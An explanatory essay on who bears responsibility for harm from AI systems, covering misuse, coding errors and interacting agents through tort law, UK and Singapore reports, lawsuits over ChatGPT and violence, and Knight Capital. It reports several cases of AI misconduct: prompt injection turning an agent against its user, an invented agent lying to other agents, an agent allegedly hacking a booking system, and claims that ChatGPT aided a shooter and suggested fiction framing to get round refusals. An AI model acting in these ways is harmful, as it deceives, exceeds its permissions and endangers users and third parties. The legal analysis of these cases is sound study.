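# Who is responsible for harm from AI misuse, programming errors and interacting AI agents

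## Misuse, error and interaction, and what responsibility means

Private law and moral philosophy both address who is responsible when an AI system injures a person, destroys property or loses someone money. Courts have long dealt with harmful machines, and much of that law applies to AI. It is harder to apply to recent AI systems for two reasons. They act on the world directly, whereas earlier systems mostly produced text or scores for a person to act on. A single product also usually contains the work of several firms, any of which may have contributed to the harm.

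### AI agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a goal a person has set. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the usual design, in which a large language model does the planning and uses tools, mostly ordinary code, to query a database, search the web or run a program. The model is generally non-deterministic, meaning that the same instruction can lead to different actions on different occasions, while a tool given the same input normally does the same thing each time. This difference matters for proof, because an expert can read a tool's code and find the faulty line but cannot do the same for a model, whose behaviour comes from its training.

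A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents that exchange messages or react to one another, whether or not one firm runs them all. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a literature review in which a lead agent divides the question among subagents working in parallel. One firm can see the whole system in that case, but IMDA expects agents to deal increasingly with other organisations' agents, and then perhaps nobody will be able to see all of it.

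The Singapore paper came from a working group of more than 20 people, including academics, private lawyers and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The group described each party's role in making and running an agent and, more usefully, what each party can and cannot control.

| Party | Role | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Training data, safety testing, built-in guardrails, stated limits on use | How others adapt, prompt and use the model |
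| Tooling provider | Supplies the tools an agent calls | The tool's code, security and access rules | When an agent calls the tool, and in what context |
| System provider | Builds the agent as a product | Choice of tools, order of tasks, standing instructions, approval features | How the deployer relies on the product, and the data it supplies |
| Deployer | Runs the agent in a business | Permissions, the tasks it is for, human oversight | Flaws in the system's design, outages of outside tools |
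| User | Gives the agent tasks | Goals and limits, monitoring, approvals | Flaws in the system's design, outages of outside tools |
| Third party | Suffers the effects without a contract with those who made or used the agent | Very little beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | Everything above |

IMDA offers these as archetypes, and one company can fill several of these roles. A model developer that sells its own assistant to the public is also a system provider. Longer chains include firms that host the platform for building agents or run the software that coordinates the steps of a workflow.

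### Three origins of harm

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to do harm or break its terms of use, such as when a hacker uses an agent to attack a power grid.

A programming error is a mistake in code or configuration that makes a system behave differently from its makers' specification, the statement of what it should do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, from validation, which means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. Verification is meant to catch programming errors, but a system that passes every such check can still cause harm if its specification was wrong.

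Interaction harm arises from how several AI systems affect one another, although nobody misuses them and each works as specified. Such hazards can be absent when each agent runs alone, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), so tests of single agents do not predict them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The evidence comes mostly from experiments and theory, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described the evidence from deployed systems as limited.

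*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a similar distinction. It sorts AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, depending partly on which actor, if any, has bad intent. The grouping is meant to help match precautions to risks, not to assign fault. Structural risks come closest to interaction harm, but they include only harms that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This excludes many interaction harms, which one extra check by one participant would have stopped.

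Misalignment, where an AI system in some sense knowingly acts against its developer's intent, does not fit exactly into any of the three origins. The trained model may do something nobody asked for even when the user's instruction was innocent and the programmers made no mistake. The result resembles that of a programming error, but there is no faulty line of code.

Real cases also mix these origins. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and that many concrete scenarios combine several. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in something like a web page. When an agent loads the page while doing a legitimate task, the hidden text redirects it against its own user. The attacker has misused the agent, but the attack succeeds only because the system does not reliably separate its user's instructions from other text, and the user could fairly complain about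 that too.

These categories can also mix when nobody intends harm. One agent's error becomes the next agent's input, and the damage can grow well beyond what the first agent could have done alone. Agents that share a model or a tool may fail in the same way at the same moment. The categories are still useful because they help an investigator identify who may be responsible. In a case of misuse, that is whoever gave the order, and for a programming error it is whoever wrote or sold the code, but harm from interaction doesn't point to anyone in particular.

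### The cold-storage example

An invented case illustrates the differences. A food wholesaler runs an agent, X, that arranges storage and transport. Two carriers run their own agents, Y and Z. A rival of the wholesaler has a consignment in a cold store. The two carriers share the booking for its slot, because one delivered the goods and the other will collect them. The rival arranged the storage and transport through a freight broker and has no contract with the wholesaler, either carrier or any firm that built the software.

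X asks Y and Z to free a slot. Within the same hour, both carriers cancel the booking that covers the rival's goods. Under the store's rules, either cancellation alone is enough for the goods to be removed. Staff move the pallets to an unrefrigerated bay, the goods spoil, and the rival loses $90,000.

Those facts stay fixed, and only the reason for the cancellations changes.

In the misuse version, a manager at the wholesaler wants to ruin the rival and orders X to get the rival's goods out of the store. X tells Y and Z that the slot is empty, and they cancel.

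In the error version, the wholesaler only wants to cancel its own slot, booking 0417. Y and Z use the same booking software, and a bug in it drops the leading zero, so both agents cancel booking 417, which belongs to the rival.

In the interaction version, X needs space and asks the carriers about the rival's slot. Y replies that it has no deliveries left to make, and Z replies that it has no collection scheduled. Both replies are true, because the goods have arrived and the rival has not yet asked for them back. X takes the replies as confirmation that the slot is free and requests its release. Y and Z each follow a rule that looks sound, which is to cancel a slot only after another firm's agent has confirmed that it is not in use. Each counts the messages from the other two as that confirmation, although nobody has looked inside the store.

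The wholesaler and the carriers are deployers here, the manager is a user, the maker of the booking software is a tooling provider, and the rival is the third party. In the interaction version, each agent meets its own specification, but nobody wrote one for the three agents together, so there is nothing to verify their combined behavior against.

### Four senses of responsibility

Saying that someone is responsible for the spoiled goods could mean at least four things: that they caused the loss, deserve blame for it, are legally liable for it, or have to pay for it.

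Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these senses. A storm can be causally responsible for a wrecked house, but nobody thinks the storm did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* therefore distinguishes causal responsibility from moral responsibility. It also sets aside the forward-looking sense of responsibility as a duty, as when a lawyer "has a responsibility" to a client.

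Philosophers usually name two conditions for blame. The person must have acted with enough freedom (the control condition) and been sufficiently aware of what they were doing (the knowledge or "epistemic" condition). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow from it, and that he could do something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he lacked the first kind of awareness and therefore most of the others.

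But ignorance can itself be blameworthy. Suppose John works at the gym and threw away the operating booklet without reading it. Most philosophers hold that his ignorance then does not excuse him, and many explain this by tracing his blame for the injury to Mary's arm back to his earlier carelessness. They disagree about how much he must have foreseen. Some require him to have believed that this specific kind of injury might follow, others only that someone might get hurt. The condition is often stated in terms of what he could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not he did.

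John's accident also shows that a person can be responsible in one of the four senses but not in another. He caused the broken arm. If his mistake was honest and reasonable, he is not to blame. If Mary sues for negligence, a court will compare his conduct with that of a reasonable person in his position, so he could be liable even if he was sincerely doing his best. His employer may also be liable without having done anything wrong, because the law commonly holds employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The gym's insurer may well pay the damages instead of either of them.

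Some laws deliberately separate who pays for harm from who is at fault. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, explains that under Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and then seeks to recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer best placed to have prevented the crash.

The opposite mismatch, where blame seems called for but no one meets the conditions for it, is more troubling. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy in its checks and management, but the courts imposed no penalty that seemed to fit because they could not identify individuals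 who were seriously enough at fault.

AI agents make such mismatches more likely because different parties hold the control and the knowledge. The model developer has the most influence over an agent's general behavior but knows the least about what any given business will do with it. The deployer and the user know the task and its dangers but cannot change the model. Blame requires both control and knowledge, and each party tends to have much of one and little of the other. IMDA's group agreed that the agents themselves are not legal persons, so X, Y and Z can be responsible for the spoiled goods only in the causal sense, and any liability must fall on a person or a company.

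### Negligence, strict liability and contract

The law of tort lets an injured person claim compensation from someone with whom they have no contract. Its workhorse is negligence, liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care that one owed to the person harmed. The elements are much the same across common-law countries. On IMDA's account a claimant has to show that:

- the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care, which in Singapore depends on whether harm was foreseeable, how close the relationship between the two was, and considerations of policy;
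- the defendant fell below the standard of care that the situation required;
- that failure caused the loss;
- the loss was not too remote, meaning that it was of a type a reasonable person would have foreseen;
- the loss is real and has a provable amount.

Judges decide what counts as "reasonable care" by looking at industry standards, research, official guidance and other legal requirements, so the standard changes as knowledge of a product's risks improves. Normally the claimant must prove all of this. The owner of the spoiled goods would therefore have to reconstruct what happened inside software belonging to at least three other companies.

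Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, though the claimant must still connect the defendant to the harm. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. It stands for the rule that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land is liable for the damage if it escapes, however careful they were. Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for defective products, is often strict as well. When everyone was careful, the defendant bears the loss under strict liability, whereas the victim would bear it under negligence. Interface points out that strict liability suits cases where it is clear who should be responsible but hard for the victim to prove carelessness. Strict liability helps less when it is unclear which of several parties caused the damage.

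Many losses never come under these rules because the businesses involved have already agreed by contract who bears them. IMDA's group thought this was an effective approach. For example, a company whose purchasing agent buys goods all week, with a human reviewing the orders only on Fridays, can negotiate a right to undo any purchase within seven days. English lawyers also start with contracts. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement on non-deliberate harm prepared for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body whose earlier statements courts have cited widely. According to Slaughter and May's summary, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a contract will often allocate the risk, and where there is no contract, negligence often determines who is liable.

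Under the rule of privity, a contract ordinarily binds only those who made it, and only they can enforce it. The wholesaler and the carriers might agree to cap a carrier's liability for a wrongful cancellation at the price of the slot, and that cap would usually hold between them. But the rival never agreed to it, and cannot sue on any promise of careful handling that the carriers gave the wholesaler. Leaving aside whatever its broker promised, the rival has to claim its $90,000 in tort. The other parties' contracts may still matter there, because in Singapore the contracts surrounding a dispute can affect whether a court finds a duty of care. IMDA's group considered that a disclaimer might narrow that duty or prevent it from arising.

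## When a person misuses an AI system

A person who deliberately uses an AI system to hurt someone is easy to hold liable. They had control, knew what they were doing and intended the harm, so nobody has to argue about what a reasonable user would have done. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing the accused gunman for battery and wrongful death, and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, for negligence, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*.

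The claim against OpenAI is much more contested, but it is also more likely to produce money. People who commit violent crimes are often dead, in prison or poor, and insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate harm. An AI company can usually pay. But the company didn't fire the gun, and courts have long been reluctant to hold one person liable for what another freely chose to do.

### The intervening act

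Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. This test alone would include too many people, such as the steelmaker whose metal went into a knife used in a stabbing. Courts therefore add other limits. For example, a later act, usually a person's free choice, may relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Lawyers call this an intervening act and say that it "breaks the chain of causation", even though the earlier conduct is still a but-for cause.

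H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic philosophical defence of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In their best-known example, a man drops a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette. Hart and Honoré concluded that a free, informed and deliberate act starts a new causal chain. They thought that people ordinarily reason about causes this way and that the law was right to follow them.

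An act must be free, deliberate and informed to start a new causal chain. An act done under threat, by a small child or on false information does not qualify, and responsibility can pass back to whoever made the threat or told the lie. Hart and Honoré also accepted that someone who doesn't cause a harm in this strict sense can still be responsible for it if they persuaded another person to do it or provided an opportunity that people commonly exploit.

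The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that people cause each other's voluntary acts all the time. He argued that the more predictable an act is, the weaker the case for treating it as the start of a new causal chain. This matters for AI companies because some misuse of a popular system is close to certain, even if nobody can predict who will do it. American law in particular has moved towards Feinberg's position.

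### When misuse does not excuse the maker

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of American law that courts often follow, although it does not bind them. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's wrongdoing. Under section 34, when an independent act also contributes to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

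Under these rules, a court asks why the defendant's conduct was careless. If it was careless because somebody might do exactly what the criminal then did, the crime is no defence. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the decorator still had to pay, because the risk of theft was the reason for locking the door.

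The same reasoning limits liability. Suppose a company carelessly releases a model with no filter on instructions for making explosives. If a user builds a bomb with the model's help, the resulting injuries fall within the risk that made the release careless. If another user has the model write flattering letters to swindle a pensioner, the pensioner's loss falls outside that risk, and the pensioner would need to show that the company was careless in some other way.

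People generally have no legal duty to stop strangers from committing crimes, but they may have one if they have some control over the wrongdoer or a special relationship with them. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders slipped away from their supervising officers and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that situation must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No settled rule gives chatbot companies the same duty, though the comparison is obvious when the company has read the user's plans.

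A third exception, negligent entrustment, covers someone who gives a dangerous thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. Florida's Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a shop in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), where a clerk had sold a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. Liability depends on what the supplier knew about the particular person. A company that lets anyone open an account knows almost nothing about a new user, but it may know a lot about one whose conversations its staff have reviewed. A plaintiff would also have to persuade the court that providing access to an online service counts as handing over a thing.

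### The Taskforce's knife

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final legal statement, published on 7 July 2026, gives a detailed but non-binding opinion on how these principles apply to AI under English law. It compares the AI developer to a knife manufacturer. As Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains, the manufacturer presumably knows that some buyers will stab people, but it is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation.

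The Taskforce concluded that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, with two exceptions. The first is when the AI was "obviously dangerous", which Freshfields connects to a lack of suitable safeguards. The second is when the defendant "had the power to prevent the misuse" and ought to have used it, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The Taskforce added that the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to arise. Some accounts omit these exceptions, which makes developers' risk of liability look smaller than the Taskforce described. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, for example, states that misuse by independent bad actors breaks the chain of causation.

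A developer might also be liable for creating a "source of danger". The Taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a court would hold a developer responsible for building a system without suitable safeguards while knowing what harm it could do, but expected such cases to be rare. In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman doubts that the knife analogy is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model could have far more serious and widespread consequences. The firm points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), where the Court of Appeal found it at least arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of care after selling a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably go to Bangladesh's dangerous breaking yards. A&O Shearman still expects general-purpose developers to be held liable very rarely, because English courts dislike duties owed to an indeterminate class of people and most established developers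 have extensive safeguards that may well satisfy the standard of care.

Apart from severity, the analogy is also weak because a knife manufacturer has no control over a knife after selling it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers receives every request before the system answers, and it can refuse the request, warn the user or close the account. Under OpenAI's published policy, which one of the Florida lawsuits quotes, the company routes conversations to a small trained team when it detects users planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police.

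An AI system's generality is a good reason to be lenient about what its developer could have predicted at release, because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a system that drafts contracts, tutors children and writes software. But generality doesn't justify much leniency once a reviewer has seen a particular user's plans, because closing one account is no harder on a general-purpose chatbot than on a narrow one. The Taskforce's sliding scale therefore makes sense for the "obviously dangerous" exception but much less sense for the "power to prevent" exception.

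Monitoring has drawbacks. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and an automated detector catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. That produces about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Sending every flag to the police would expose many innocent people's private conversations and would probably make the real threats harder to find. It would therefore be unreasonable to require the provider to act on every flag, but it could reasonably be required to have people review the worst ones and to act sensibly on what they find.

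If a company's legal duty grows with what it knows, it may also be tempted not to monitor for misuse. A&O Shearman discusses a similar worry, that developers may be discouraged from issuing safety updates by the Taskforce's view that doing so may make them more likely to owe a duty of care. The firm thinks the fear of liability for *not* issuing updates would probably outweigh this disincentive. The same reasoning applies to monitoring only if courts are prepared to treat a failure to monitor as careless in itself.

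The knife analogy fits best when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run on their own machines. The developer then cannot monitor requests or close accounts. Its last real chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to publish, and a court would have to consider how obviously dangerous the model was at that point.

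### Lawsuits over users' violence

Many lawsuits in American courts now raise these arguments. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 earlier suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Most of the suits are about ChatGPT. A smaller group concerns violence or crime against other people.

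The largest legal action arises from a shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself. According to one complaint, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". The company banned the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Bond reports that the plaintiffs also accuse executives of overruling a safety team that wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to notify the police.

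Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 more people who were present at the shooting sued in September. Edelson PC (2026), the families' law firm, lists their claims as negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair competition. The provincial government is also suing.

The suits make two accusations, which the law treats differently. The first is that OpenAI failed to warn anybody. There is generally no legal duty to control strangers, so the plaintiffs need an exception to that rule, and the flagged account is their best evidence for one. The second is that ChatGPT made the attack easier or more likely. On this accusation, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI created a risk rather than merely failing to remove one.

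No court has yet ruled on either accusation. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the federal court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. On 8 December, she ordered their release, except for narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter "a central issue in these cases" (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026), so the logs should bear mainly on the second accusation.

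The Florida State University suits depend much more on what the chatbot told its user. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which the wounded bystander Elizabeth Mall filed in July, describes months of conversations about loneliness, suicide, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. It alleges that ChatGPT identified the accused gunman's weapons from photographs, explained how to use them and told him when the student union was busiest. The attack began during the lunchtime period ChatGPT had given. Martin (2026) reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that state authorities have also disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information on timing, location and weapons.

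Mall's lawyers list 16 precautions they call feasible, including detecting risk that builds up across conversations, automatically escalating cases to human reviewers and suspending dangerous users. They also quote OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Causation is a weak point in this complaint. Mall's lawyers claim that the gunman could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. That is hard to believe, because he was a student who already had two guns and knew the campus. Mall's lawyers also say the shotgun failed to fire, so any advice about loading it injured nobody. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, the earlier suit by the widow, Vandana Joshi, claims only that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor" in the harm. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) reports that her lawyers plead defective design,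 failure to warn and negligent entrustment as well as negligence. They also argue that section 230, the federal law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, does not apply, because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

OpenAI has said publicly that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime" (Claims Journal, 2026). It has asked the court to dismiss one of the Florida suits, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That defence is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because Mall complains that nobody at OpenAI ever looked at the conversations, while the Tumbler Ridge families say that trained staff looked and recognised the danger. The Florida court also has to consider free speech. Joshi has argued that the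 First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The intervening-act defence is weakest where the AI system helped to produce the state of mind behind the user's act. In August 2025 a 56-year-old man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). If this is true, he acted on false beliefs that the product had strengthened, so he did not make the free and informed choice that Hart and Honoré had in mind.

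In the Greenwich litigation, the son's estate has a separate federal suit over his suicide. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it in favour of the state proceedings, a ruling that concerns only procedure. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), one of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and a company might know that its chatbot endangers users without knowing that it endangers their relatives.

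A stalking case, also filed in April, may be the clearest test of the power to prevent. The plaintiff alleges that her former partner harassed her with psychological reports about her that he had fabricated using ChatGPT. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, say OpenAI's safety system had earlier flagged the man for "mass casualty weapons" and a human reviewer restored his account. Section 34 could still be an obstacle for her. The flag is evidence that he was dangerous, but OpenAI can reply that it was warned about weapons, not harassment with fake reports.

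In most of these cases, plaintiffs will have to prove that the AI maker was negligent in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Norms about what counts as reasonable care are still forming.

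Tort law can hold both the user and the manufacturer liable for the same injury, each for their own conduct, so making the company pay doesn't excuse the user. This answers a commenter quoted in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (johnswentworth, 2023), who called manufacturer liability for misuse "an absurd overreach which ignores people's agency". The user's agency does mean that misuse alone doesn't show that the maker is at fault, and the plaintiff has to identify something the maker itself did wrong.

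### Reckless, heedless and determined users

Many users who cause harm don't intend to. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. He seems to have made the request casually, with no idea that the agent would hack anything. If he had known that it sometimes broke into websites and still told it to get him in by any means, he would have been reckless, meaning that he consciously took an unjustified risk with other people's interests.

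In both versions, the maker lacks the defence it would have if the user had deliberately misused the system. The user never chose the hacking, so no free, informed and deliberate act of harm breaks the chain of causation. The reckless user is liable for his own carelessness, and the maker may be liable too. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

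When a user ignores an AI system's warnings, the legal result depends on who is hurt. If it is the user, English courts can reduce the damages for contributory negligence, but this defence cannot defeat the claim entirely. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's examples of such negligence, which are failing to follow a system's instructions and warnings and failing to step in when errors first appear. If a third party is hurt, courts have no such reason to reduce the damages, because the victim ignored no warning. The user's neglect is then a second source of liability, and the maker can use the warning only as evidence that it took care.

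Users who deliberately break safeguards look like the clearest misusers, since their effort shows that they knew the maker forbade what they were doing. The safeguards also help the maker show that it took precautions, but they help less if they were easy to break, particularly if the maker already knew of the method. Presenting a violent plan as fiction is a well-known way around a chatbot's refusals. CP24 notes a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT itself advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to do this. If the released logs confirm that, OpenAI will find it hard to attribute the evasion to her alone. Her second account raises the similar question of what a reasonable company does to keep a banned user from signing up again.

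### The manager's order

The wholesaler's manager in the misuse version of the cold-storage example is liable. He intended to ruin the rival, and his order to agent X caused everything that followed. The cancellations do not break the chain of causation, because the carriers' agents, Y and Z, and the staff who moved the pallets all acted on X's lie that the slot was empty. The fact that X chose the lie does not excuse him, since it was a means to exactly the result he asked for.

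The rival would probably do best to sue the wholesaler, which is more likely than the manager to have the $90,000 that the rival lost. Slaughter and May note that an employer cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a person, but can be vicariously liable for an employee's use of one. To avoid liability, the wholesaler would have to argue that the manager was pursuing a private grudge. That is hard to argue because he used the company's own agent against one of its competitors while arranging the company's storage.

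The carriers could also be liable. It is careless to cancel a booking without checking partly because a competitor might have sent a false message, so under section 19 the manager's dishonesty would not automatically excuse the carriers. Z's carrier is more likely to be liable because it was supposed to collect the goods and had not done so, which was reason enough to doubt that the slot was empty. Y's carrier had only delivered goods and could more plausibly believe that somebody had since taken them away.

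The firms that built X and trained its model should not be held responsible. An agent that books storage is not obviously dangerous, and nothing in the example suggests that either firm saw the order or had any warning about the manager. That would change if, for example, the system provider had left X running after receiving complaints that it lied to carriers to free up space.

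## When the fault is a programming error or a defective design

When nobody meant any harm, engineers investigating an accident ask whether the system met its specification, while courts ask whether somebody was careless or whether the product was unsafe. A maker can therefore be liable for a system that met its specification.

### Four kinds of fault

Software that handles a carrier's bookings could go wrong in any of these ways:

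| Fault | Example | Does it breach the specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding mistake | The program drops the zero from booking 0417 and cancels booking 417 | Yes |
| Design defect | The program cancels bookings at once, because its makers never planned a confirmation step | No, the specification itself is unsafe |
| Missing warning | The maker knows that the program misreads some date formats and does not tell customers | Usually not, since a specification covers the program and not the manual |
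| Undesired learned behaviour | A model treats an unanswered message as consent, because silence often came before approval in its training data | Often there is nothing to breach |

American product liability law classifies most of these faults as one of three kinds of defect. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect when reasonable instructions would have done so.

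The distinction between manufacturing and design defects comes from factories, where a cracked bottle differs from the other bottles on the line. A coding mistake resembles a manufacturing defect because the program departs from what its maker intended, but it also resembles a design defect because every copy has it. The label matters in court because a plaintiff who alleges a manufacturing defect does not have to propose a better design.

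Learned behaviour fits even less well. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares ordinary programs, where a programmer writes the rules, with a spam filter that develops its own rules from examples. A filter that hides an email from a hospital could still meet its maker's promise of 99% accuracy, because the promise covers thousands of messages and not any particular one. Developers do write down some of the behaviour they want, and an agent that disregards an explicit instruction violates a definite standard, but developers can't write rules against behaviour that nobody has thought of.

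Herbosch argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that victims would not have to redesign a system that its own developers don't fully understand. The argument works well when the data differ from what the developer intended, for example because contractors mislabelled a tenth of the images. It is less convincing when the developer collected exactly the data it planned to collect and the plan was poor, because the product then matches its intended design and the complaint is about that design.

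### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written new code for its order router, the system that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to market. The router ran on eight servers, and the technician who copied the new code to them missed one.

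The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described what happened next in an October 2013 order. The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order had been filled, but Knight had moved that counter in 2005 and never retested the function. When marked orders reached the eighth server, it therefore kept sending trades after those orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

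Knight's staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse by switching on Power Peg there too.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have adequate risk controls. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and no adequate control to stop the router from flooding the market with orders. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them.

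Attribution was easy because one firm wrote, installed, ran and used the router. Knight knew what the router was meant to do and could compare the faulty server with seven correct ones. Because the code was deterministic, engineers could read it and trace the failure. Knight bore most of the loss itself, so the case did not depend on an outsider proving what had happened inside its computers. The SEC only had to show that the controls were inadequate.

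### Blame for a mistake nobody noticed

The SEC penalised the firm, not the technician, who presumably believed all eight servers had the new code. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can deserve blame for a mistake like this.

Gideon Rosen argues in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant, as John was when he left the gym's booklet unread. But the person may not have noticed that earlier failure either, and then the same question arises about it. For Rosen, blame must trace back to a moment when the person knew what they ought to do, all things considered, and did something else. Such moments are hard to identify, even in one's own life, so Rosen concludes that we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame. On this view, the technician is to blame if they knew they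 should go through a checklist and couldn't be bothered, but not if they lost count.

George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), and Randolph Clarke, in *Omissions* (2014), reject the demand for an earlier knowing lapse. They think a person can be blameworthy just for falling below a standard they were able to meet. In one of Sher's examples, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there holds her up for hours, and she forgets the dog. Most people would blame her, although she never decided to put the dog at risk. The technician had done the job correctly seven times, which shows that they were also able to meet the standard.

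Rosen's defenders can reply that a general ability isn't enough. People can't decide to remember something while they have forgotten it, and nothing may have prompted the technician to count the servers again. Sher would answer that memory and attention belong to the person as much as deliberate choices do, so a lapse in memory or attention can be that person's own failure. The two sides disagree about whether people deserve blame only for their choices or also for how well their abilities work when it matters.

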